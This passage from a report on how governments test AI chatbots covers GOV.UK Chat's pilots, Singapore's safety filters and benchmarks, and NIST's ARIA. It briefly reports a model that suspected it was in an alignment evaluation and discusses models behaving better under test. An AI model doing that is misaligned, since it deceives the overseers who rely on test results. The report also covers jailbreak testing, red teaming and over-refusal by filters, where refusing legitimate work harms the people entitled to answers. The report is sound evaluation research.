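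The updated version of a separate, binding policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and makes impact assessments mandatory, the Digital Transformation Agency announced. The APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, says agencies must assess the risk of every AI use during the design phase and report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency for review. The first of the new requirements began on 15 June 2026 and the rest were due in December, so it is too early to say whether they have stopped any unsuitable systems.

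The agency has also issued an addendum on AI agents, which Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes as best-practice guidance that leaves the existing requirements in place.

### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to launch

GOV.UK Chat searches the British government's published guidance and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 and then tested it with the public in stages.

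| Stage | Users | Questions | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | – | Improve accuracy and test again |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Test a new version in the GOV.UK app |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Open it to all users of the app |
| Unpublicised launch, March to May 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Launch it officially on 14 May |

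Before the pilot with invited users, civil servants tried to break the chatbot and a dozen users tested it. Of the 157 people surveyed after the pilot, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). But experts who graded a sample of the answers found a few hallucinations and concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the government's website. GDS decided to keep improving the chatbot before offering it more widely.

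GDS limited the next pilot to people looking for business guidance. Specialists from the tax authority, HMRC, scored answers for accuracy, and the team compared answers with examples by its own writers, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS argued that nobody in the industry had reached 100% accuracy, so it would have to manage the remaining risk with warnings and links to the guidance.

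The team built test sets that pair users' questions with an "ideal answer". *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published by Britain's technology department (DSIT) in October 2025, lists the measures that judge models apply to the replies. They include factual precision, normally the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the ideal answer's facts that it includes. If the ideal answer has five facts and a reply makes four claims, three of which match, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A short, cautious reply could have perfect precision but leave out an important condition. The team's software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs such comparisons on one component at a time.

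People also graded conversations by hand, because the judge models could be wrong. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including accuracy, completeness, consistency and whether an answer keeps to the government's guidance. Each change to the chatbot had to aim to improve at least one of these without making any other worse. This rule is useful for choosing between versions, but it doesn't determine when a version is good enough to launch.

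#### The case for launching

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) attributes the increase to the team's own work and to better models. The chatbot had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then to Anthropic's Claude, so it needed the kind of repeated testing Boban recommends.

GDS defines accuracy strictly. An answer must meet every standard for published guidance, and many that failed were only incomplete. However, the chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy and response rates apply to the same questions, about 79% of them got an accurate answer. The team reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, so sampling error is small, and differences between topics are a bigger concern.

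GDS also reported that the chatbot had blocked all 508 attempts to jailbreak it during the web and app pilots, though that count would not include undetected attacks. The AI Security Institute took part in red teaming, and a separate security check also covered jailbreaks. DSIT reported that both found the chatbot resilient overall but could not guarantee that every attack would fail.

The evidence that users liked it more was weaker. In the app pilot, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. GDS analysed only 45 survey responses, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. DSIT reported that GOV.UK Chat was faster and easier than browsing the website but only "comparable" to using its search engine. For users who already search well, the main benefit may be that they can ask follow-up questions.

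GDS decided that the time savings, the higher accuracy and the performance of its safeguards justified opening the chatbot to everyone with the app. It started the rollout without publicity on 26 March 2026 so that the team could watch real use before attracting more people. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that performance had matched the pilot's by the official launch. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

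#### What outside testers found

LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the group praised a clear answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due. In fact, the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large sum.

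Another answer had a misleading first line. The group asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no, which is right only if the person's total income stays below £35,000. The answer later included a suggestion to check the threshold, but a user in a hurry might not read that far.

LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, although it acknowledged its sample was much smaller than the government's. LITRG and the government could both be right, because if a third of questions were about tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 90%. Tax was among the most popular subjects after the March launch, so GDS should publish accuracy for each topic.

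Researchers can also test other models on similar questions with CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark that the Open Data Institute has released with its code. Unlike GDS's own test sets, it is public, so models could have been trained on its questions.

In August 2026 GDS still called the chatbot "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), even though anyone with the app could use it. The team had planned to start testing ways of adding it to the main website later in the year.

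### Whether rules without pass marks change decisions

GOV.UK Chat shows that a careful team can delay a product even without a pass mark. GDS held it back in early 2024, more than a year before Boban wrote his framework, because its experts thought the answers were not good enough. But GDS published no accuracy target then or when it went ahead in 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether a score of 85% would have led to another delay.

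A framework can still influence a decision by making a team record its targets before seeing the results, and by making a named official responsible for the launch. Boban recommends both. But a team under pressure can set an easy target, or miss a hard one and launch anyway. Boban's framework allows a launch with a known safety or ethical problem that the team cannot fix, if those overseeing the project explicitly accept it. Australia's required tests have a similar limit, because an agency can satisfy criterion 103 by running a stress test, however badly the system performs.

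Consequences seem to matter more than a minimum accuracy figure. The American budget office sets no minimum accuracy either, but it told agencies to stop using high-impact AI that did not meet its rules by a fixed date, and the Department of Veterans Affairs retired or pulled back four uses. Without a binding limit, officials can disregard inconvenient evidence, as British police leaders did when they raised a face recognition threshold because of bias and then returned it to its earlier level.

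A single national pass mark would be a mistake, because 90% may be adequate for questions about library opening hours but not for questions about tax on a house. Each service could instead publish its own limits in advance and say what will happen if it misses them. For example, before GOV.UK Chat moves to the main website, GDS could require specialists to mark 300 randomly chosen answers on each topic and find none that would cost the user money. By the rule of three, the rate of such errors in a topic that passed would probably be below 1%. Ten topics would take 3,000 marked answers, a little over twice the number of questions the team reviewed in the app pilot. A single answer like the one about the sister's house would keep tax questions off the website until the team had fixed the problem and repeated the test.

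## Singapore's tests for local languages and government applications

British and Australian guidance leaves most testing to the team that builds a service. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) offers other agencies a shared service, Litmus, for testing the chatbots and other language-model applications they build. GovTech's testers also have to account for how Singaporeans write, because one message to a public chatbot may mix English with Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, and a safety filter that works well in standard English may miss a threat written in that mixture.

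### Turning a general risk into a test

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes GovTech's method. Testers start from published lists of AI risks, work out how each risk could arise in their own applications and whether they could accept it, then check their conclusions with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. A company that makes aircraft parts, for example, would worry much more about a chatbot giving wrong technical information than about one producing hateful content.

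GovTech settled on three groups of risks for government chatbots. The first is undesirable content, which includes hate, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The second is specialised advice on legal, financial and medical questions, which is a risk because people may trust a government chatbot's unqualified advice too much. The third is political content, which could make the public service look partisan. GovTech's *How It Works* (2025) lists Litmus tests for all three groups, plus security tests that disguise an attack as role-play.

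A team then drops the tests that don't suit its application. A chatbot that teaches biology can skip the medical tests because it should answer medical questions. Other cases are less clear. One of GovTech's test prompts is a question about whether it is all right to take Panadol with an antihistamine. A tax chatbot should decline to answer, but a health service might want its chatbot to answer, and would then need to test the answer's accuracy instead.

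GovTech tried the method on two public chatbots before their launch. It assembled 1,600 basic prompts and put them into attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones, 21 for each basic prompt. The testers sent prompts to the complete application and read only its replies, so the tests covered its instructions and filters as well as the model. A second language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, which GovTech uses as a stand-in for safety.

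The safety score is the share of replies that are safe, so a chatbot that refused every question would score 100%. Goh and colleagues warn that the score does not measure usefulness. They set no pass mark, and advise teams to treat their first score as a baseline and review the failures by hand.

The 33,600 harder prompts are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials. If they were independent and none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate for such attacks below about one in 11,000. But a chatbot that resists one version of a request will probably resist many of the others. If all 21 versions always passed or failed together, the test would amount to only 1,600 independent trials, and the bound would be about one in 530.

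Goh and colleagues say the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before launch, but do not give either chatbot's score.

### From a failed test to a filter

Litmus results help agencies decide which safeguards to install, according to GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly*. A companion service, Sentinel, supplies filters that look for unsafe or irrelevant content before it reaches the model or the user.

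Suppose Litmus sends 200 requests for investment tips to a chatbot for small businesses, and the chatbot answers 30. The team then turns on a filter for financial advice and repeats the test, and the chatbot answers only two. But if the filter also blocks 5% of ordinary questions about business grants, and the chatbot gets 20,000 of those a month, 1,000 questions a month will go unanswered. The safety score would not include these refusals, so the team should also test a set of legitimate questions before and after installing the filter.

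GovTech has built a local filter, LionGuard 2. Gabriel Chua, one of its developers, said in GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that Western companies' filters fall short in Singapore because people mix languages and use slang. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI* describes LionGuard 2's coverage of Tamil as partial.

### RabakBench, a safety test in four languages

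Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured such gaps in *Lost in Localization*. Their benchmark, RabakBench, contains 1,341 short texts in Singlish, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and "rabak" is local slang for "extreme".

#### Writing, labelling and translating the texts

The team took comments from local web forums and used templates to turn some of them into requests to a chatbot. It also had a language model write Singlish texts meant to fool five existing filters, while a second model analyzed the results and suggested improvements. An attempt succeeded if a filter missed something harmful or flagged something harmless. A person then removed texts that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

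This made the test hard but not entirely fair. The benchmark includes texts chosen because one of the five filters had got them wrong, and four of those filters were among the 13 that the team later compared. The team left out the fifth, an earlier version of GovTech's own LionGuard.

Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 texts for six kinds of harm. The team gave the same texts to six language models, picked the three that agreed best with the people, and let those three label the whole set by majority vote. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

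κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The three models averaged a kappa of 0.70 against the human consensus. About 77% of the texts were labelled unsafe. Two labellers who each called 77% of texts unsafe at random would agree on about 65% of them, so for a safe-or-unsafe label, a kappa of 0.70 means agreement on about 89% of texts, which is good but leaves about one label in nine in dispute.

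The phrase "jump down MRT track", a reference to Singapore's metro, shows how hard the labelling is. Chua and colleagues criticise filters for treating it as a serious sign of self-harm when Singaporeans commonly say it out of frustration. Yet their instructions to the labelling models give a sentence containing the phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. A filter could therefore be scored as correct for flagging the phrase, even though the team describes doing so as a mistake.

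Translation was difficult because many models soften abuse or misread slang. Professionals in Singapore chose or wrote 20 reference translations for each language over three rounds. GPT-4o mini then translated every text, using the most relevant references as examples. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original.

People rated a sample of 200 machine translations from 1 to 5. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, both close to the reference translations. Tamil averaged 2.49, while its reference translations averaged 3.30. Much Singlish slang comes from Hokkien and Malay and has no direct Tamil equivalent.

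#### How the filters did

Chua and colleagues tested five commercial filters and eight open ones at their default settings. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe texts the filter catches, FP is the number of safe texts it wrongly flags, and FN is the number of unsafe texts it misses. The table lists six of the 13 filters and gives F1 as a percentage.

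| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

About 1,027 of the 1,341 texts in each language are unsafe. The Tamil score for Amazon's Bedrock filter means that it caught three or four of them, however many false alarms it raised. In Singlish, it caught between 510 and 670. If a ministry had tested this filter only in Singlish and then opened its chatbot to Tamil speakers, the filter would have missed almost all unsafe text in Tamil.

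At its default settings, Bedrock's filter probably wasn't suited to Tamil or Chinese. It scored as low in Chinese, where the translations were good, as it did in Tamil. Bad translation can lower a filter's score, because passing a text whose insult was lost in translation still counts as a miss. But Qwen3Guard scored 83% on the same Tamil texts, and LlamaGuard 4 did better in Tamil than in any other language.

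The scores are much less useful for choosing among the best filters. A filter that flagged every text would catch all 1,027 unsafe ones, wrongly flag the 314 safe ones and have an F1 of about 86.7%, which is higher than any score in the table. Most messages to a public service are harmless, so an agency also needs to know how many safe texts a filter blocks. An agency can work this out from the texts and code that GovTech has released, although later scores may be inflated if filters have been trained on those texts.

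### Project Moonshot and the starter kit

Organisations outside government can use Project Moonshot, free software from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Like Britain's Inspect, it runs tests on any application the user connects. Moonshot combines benchmarks with modules that attack the application, and includes a tool contributed by GovTech that recognises vulgar Singlish, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*.

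IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on which tests to run. It covers five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. An organisation identifies the risks that matter, sets a threshold for each, runs the tests and then decides whether the results are good enough.

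IMDA recommends testing the whole application's output first and then its components, especially if the output is poor. For example, if a chatbot gives the wrong passport fee, testing its search component might show that it retrieved last year's page. Testers can check for bias by comparing outcomes across groups, or by changing one detail, such as an applicant's name, to see whether the decision changes.

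IMDA rejects a universal pass mark. It recommends some ready-made benchmarks, but in January 2026 it was still developing those for Singapore's law, general facts about the country and locally undesirable content. It suggested RabakBench as one alternative until the benchmark for undesirable content was ready.

### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot found

Much of IMDA's advice came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial it began with the AI Verify Foundation in February 2025. The two bodies paired 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes applications, most of them used by staff, in banks, hospitals and an airport. Among the deployers, Synapxe tested a public health chatbot and the Home Team Science and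 Technology Agency tested an office assistant.

Testers used generic benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, mainly for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. These public benchmarks could not test whether an application's answers matched the deployer's own documents, so most testers needed data specific to their application. Participants in 13 cases had trouble finding or generating that data.

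Changi General Hospital's application reads medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. A standard score for summaries may weight every fact equally, so a summary with nine of ten facts right would score 90% even if the wrong one was the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy, an error that could make the whole summary worthless. Softserve, the testing firm, therefore checked the extracted facts separately against a correct version. It also ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to determine the correct recommendation. Ordinary code could do both checks without a language model as judge.

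PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to get harmful replies from a public chatbot at Changi Airport, while Guardrails AI simulated different kinds of users with unusual questions. The testers also counted how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered, which GovTech's safety score does not count.

Most testers used language models to grade at least some of the replies, and many had people check the grades. AIDX, another testing firm, automated a multilingual test from start to finish but had a person review some of the outputs, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025). People can disagree about what even a standard measure means. "Faithfulness", for example, may require that a document supports every claim in a reply, or only that the document contradicts none of them. If a clinic's leaflet doesn't mention parking, a reply that parking is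 free fails under the stricter definition and passes under the looser one. An expert has to choose the definition for the grades to be meaningful.

Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks and used a few hundred cases. That workload is manageable, but a few hundred cases are too few to find rare failures. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That estimate is much too low, because with independent trials, 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

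IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. As a result, the pilot produced evidence about how to test applications, but not about how well the 17 applications worked.

### What agencies use and publish in 2026

Singapore's ministry for digital development told parliament in August that almost 70% of public servants used AI tools regularly (MDDI, 2026). It declined to give a count of AI systems, saying the number would not be a meaningful measure of progress.

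According to Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, agencies can get approved commercial models with built-in Sentinel filters from PlatformAI, a shared platform, and can test their applications with Litmus. GovTech labelled Litmus a proof of concept in May 2025. It has also revised IM8, the government's main technology policy, so that the controls a system needs depend on its risk, and has issued a security standard for AI agents.

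Some testing before launch seems to be compulsory, at least for staff tools. In May 2026 MDDI (2026) told parliament that AI tools undergo safety and accuracy testing before public officers use them. But neither parliamentary answer mentions Litmus, a particular test or a minimum score. An agency could presumably meet the requirement with its own tests, and outsiders cannot tell how demanding those tests would be.

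GovTech publishes scores for models, which are less informative about the applications that agencies build on them. One test in GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* uses 331 questions and answers from four government policy documents. For each question, GovTech removes the relevant information from the material it gives the model, so the model should respond that it doesn't have the information. A second model checks whether it did and grades any answer it gave instead. A score of 61% is enough to put a model in the top third. Models' weakness on this test matters for any public chatbot, because people will ask questions that its documents don't cover.

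Singapore is also trying to make outside testing more trustworthy. Md Nur reported in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that the AI Verify Foundation would accredit testing firms, with applications opening in the third quarter of 2026. The foundation will assess the firms' technical skill, finances and readiness against IMDA's testing guidelines. Accreditation should help an agency choose a competent tester, but the agency will still have to judge whether the test results justify a launch.

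### The cost of local tests and their use elsewhere

Language models greatly reduced the human work needed to build RabakBench. If six experts each spent a minute per text, labelling all 1,341 Singlish texts would take them a combined total of about 134 hours, and labelling all four languages separately would take over 500. Labelling 50 texts would take them five hours.

Finding suitable raters may be harder than paying them. Chua and colleagues had five people rate the Chinese translations but only two each for Malay and Tamil, so one strict rater could lower the average considerably. Tamil had the weakest translations and also some of the weakest checks. A sensible next step would be to pay more Tamil speakers to relabel the Tamil texts directly, starting with those on which the best filters disagree.

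Other countries could use Singapore's software fairly easily, but not its labels. RabakBench classifies abuse about sexuality as an insult rather than hate, because its list of protected traits, drawn from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, omits sexuality. It also counts swearing about the hot weather as misconduct. A British council would probably want to change both rules. Even Malaysia, which shares several of Singapore's languages, needs its own tests. In the assurance pilot, AIDX wrote attacks specific to Malaysian religious, racial and cultural sensitivities to test a chatbot that serves public-sector clients there.

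Chua and colleagues think other countries could reuse their method of collecting local texts, checking models against a few experts and translating with local examples. They have tried it only in Singapore, and it may work less well where the available models know the local language poorly. Countries can also share some of the work. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, Singapore has run a red-teaming exercise across Asia-Pacific languages with a common method, reasoning that no one party could do it alone. Tamil would be a good candidate for more shared testing, because India and Sri Lanka have far more Tamil speakers than Singapore and could supply more raters, although Singaporeans would still have to judge the local slang.

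## Why a test result from one setting may not hold in another

Singapore's testers found filters that worked fairly well in Singlish but almost not at all in Tamil. Language is only one way that a test can differ from use in a government office. Users may ask different kinds of questions from the testers, and the agency may give the model different instructions, tools or settings. The supplier may replace the model, and attackers may learn its weaknesses. The model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

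An agency has to separate these causes because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, keeping the same version of a model for years protects an office from its supplier's updates, but not from a change in the law that brings many unfamiliar questions.

### How the mix of cases changes the error rate

Suppose a benefits office tests an assistant on two types of claim. It gets 98% of routine claims right, but only 80% of hard ones, such as claims from self-employed people whose income varies. The expected error rate is the sum, over all types of task, of each type's share of the work times its error rate:

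E = Σ sₖeₖ

Here sₖ is the share of cases of type k, and eₖ is the error rate on that type. If 90% of claims are routine, E is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 3.8%. If half the claims are hard, E is 11%, almost three times as high, although the assistant is no worse at either type of claim.

A sensible decision can cause this kind of distribution shift. If the office introduces an online form that settles simple claims automatically, the assistant will be left with mostly hard ones.

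An office can allow for a different mix of cases by putting its own shares into the formula, which statisticians call reweighting. It needs a separate error rate for each type of case it handles, and those rates must stay the same in the new setting. Staff can find the shares with little work by sorting a few hundred recent claims by type, without marking any answers.

Reweighting can also show how little evidence supports a result. If the original test used 450 routine claims and 50 hard ones, the margin of error on the 96.2% is about 1.6 percentage points. Reweighting to an even mix raises it to about 5.6 points, because the 50 hard claims now determine half of the result. A tester who expects the mix to change should therefore include a larger share of hard claims than the office currently receives.

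The formula does not work for a type of case that was not in the test. Suppose claims for a new flood relief payment make up 10% of the work and the old mix makes up the rest. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 86.6% to 96.6%, depending on how the assistant handles the flood claims.

Reweighting also fails if the model behaves differently in use than it did in testing on claims of the same type. The testers may have typed in the routine claims neatly, while real claimants send photographs of crumpled payslips. The office would still count these as routine claims, but the 2% error rate would no longer apply.

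### The same question, slightly changed or asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much small changes to a question affect models' answers. The Google researchers wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a set differ in names, order or layout but require the same skill. The team asked 18 models each question six times.

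On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. On single tries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. On the stricter measure they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points.

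Part of the fall occurs because small error rates compound over 16 answers. If errors struck at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because most of its mistakes were on a few questions it nearly always got wrong.

Across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it answered differently from run to run. A tester can find a consistent error by asking the question once, but must think to ask it. Finding an intermittent error takes repeated runs.

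Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the sets with any failure had only one troublesome version. In one set about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused very few failures. A benefits office that tested one typical wording for each type of claim could easily miss such a problem.

These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody measured how often a person would answer all four versions correctly four times over.

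Results also depend on whether the task includes images. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to misreading images. On the strict measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only sets and 64% to 89% on sets that included images. The text scores are more relevant to an office whose assistant answers typed questions, and the image scores to one whose assistant reads photographed payslips.

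### ARIA: three ways of testing the same application

NIST has compared the results of different kinds of test on the same product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven chatbots for discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning trips.

The tasks stood in for more serious ones. According to NIST's report on the pilot (2025), plot spoilers represent information a system must protect, such as personal data. Meal planning represents the risks of personalised answers, including harmful bias, and travel represents the risk that a model confidently states something false.

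NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing:

- In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script of three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One meal prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a vegetarian, and another asked for them "the more raw, the better".
- In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules.
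- In field testing, people chose their own questions, chatted until they had what they needed and then filled in a questionnaire.

The Pentagon's four levels take a model from the laboratory to a mission, whereas ARIA tested a complete application at each level and changed who was using it and why.

Seven annotators checked 508 conversations for cases where a chatbot broke its rules. They found violations in 49 of 267 decisions in a calibrated set (18%), compared with 185 of 630 clear decisions in the uncalibrated marking (29%). The gap suggests that a violation rate depends partly on how annotators interpret the rules, although the two sets may cover different conversations. Some of the people in these conversations were trying to make the chatbot break its rules, so neither figure shows how often it would do so in ordinary use.

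#### Where the levels disagreed

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for three of the applications, based on expert marking of 196 test sessions and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
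|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script, experts' marks | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, experts' marks | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers' views | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, experts' marks | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers' views | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Worst level, with its combined score | Red teaming, 2.88 | Field testing, 4.29 | Fixed script, 6.30 |

Reading down the columns shows that each application did worst at a different level, so testing at any single level would not have revealed the main weakness of all three. An agency that relied on the script would have been least worried about the travel planner and might have rejected a meal planner that most field testers liked. NIST warns against comparing the columns with each other, because each is for a different application and task.

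Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the model may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

The detailed scores make the first explanation unlikely to be the main one, since experts also marked the field conversations. They scored the meal planner's basic functioning at 9.00 in the scripted test but only 1.88 in field testing. The experts answered some extra questions about the field conversations, but these don't explain the gap. On the five questions they answered at every level, the meal planner averaged 6.3 in the scripted test and 2.8 in the field, while the travel planner rose from 0.7 to 2.1.

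Field testers' ratings gave the television guide a score of 5.00, which corresponds to the midpoint of the questionnaire's seven-point scales for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. But the typical tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. The guide may have avoided spoilers by leaving out things people wanted to know, and it would still pass a test for spoilers alone.

This evidence is only suggestive, since the study was very small. A few bad conversations could account for the meal planner's 9.00, and Greenberg and colleagues did not calculate margins of error. They also warn that tests with human subjects and red teams can require substantial investment.

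Some related results are not public. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at a two-day ARIA event, but that the findings were never released.

NIST has continued with the method and issued a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026. It does not intend ARIA to be a certification programme. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, future versions will let agencies adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

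### Different tools and settings around the model

The software around a model can change its score as much as a new set of users can. ARC-AGI-3 tests a model's reasoning by having it work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to figures from the organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

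MindStudio, a software company, discussed a similar adaptation for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The adapted set-up keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio argues that this is fair for testing a product that does the same, but not for comparing the model with others tested under less favourable conditions.

If an agency's own system keeps the reasoning between steps, the adapted result is probably the better guide. If the system discards the reasoning to save money or protect data, the standard result is closer to what the agency will get.

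Agencies may also change a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering, without thinking of the result as a new system. In the Google study, Gemini 4 Carbon generated an average of about 6,600 units of reasoning text per question at high effort and 29 at low effort. Its strict score fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort. The drop was much larger on mathematical and rule-following tasks (97.5% to 55.1%) than on visual tasks (69.9% to 66.8%).

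A benefits office that chose the model for its high-effort score and then switched to low effort to save money could lose much of that accuracy. Some other models' accuracy barely changed, so the office would have to test its own model at low effort.

### Updates from the supplier

A supplier update affected Kelly and colleagues' own study. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose questions in the summer of 2026. Before they could test it properly, Google retired the model and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the retired model out of the results. An agency using the older model might not have noticed the redirection.

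Updates often improve a model. Claude Fable's strict score, for example, rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. But an upgrade that does better at one effort setting may not do better at another. At the highest effort tested, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 83.4%. At low effort, the new model scored 74.3% and the old one 80.9%. The low-effort difference is small enough to be due to chance, but an office that runs the model at low effort has no good evidence that the upgrade would help.

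### Attackers who adapt, and models that suspect a test

An attacker can change the mix of cases on purpose. Suppose a model that checks documents misses 2% of forged payslips and 20% of forged bank statements. If 90% of forgeries are payslips and the rest are bank statements, it misses 3.8% of forgeries overall. Once fraudsters learn which forgeries get through, they will send bank statements, and the miss rate will rise towards 20% even though the model hasn't changed.

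For a task that people have a reason to attack, an agency should therefore plan around the highest error rate among the types, not the average. Even that rate may be too low, because attackers also invent new methods, as NIST's testers did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The formula assumes that eₖ, the error rate measured in a test, will be the same in use. If a model follows its rules more carefully when it appears to be under test, every measured error rate will be too low, and changing the formula's weights won't correct this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

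A model's ability to recognise a test is probably a bigger concern for an agent with access to payments than for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using real past cases, with personal details changed, and sending them through the system staff normally use. An invented bribe in a mock office looks staged, but an old benefit claim looks much the same in a test as in daily work.

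### From benchmarks to office work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

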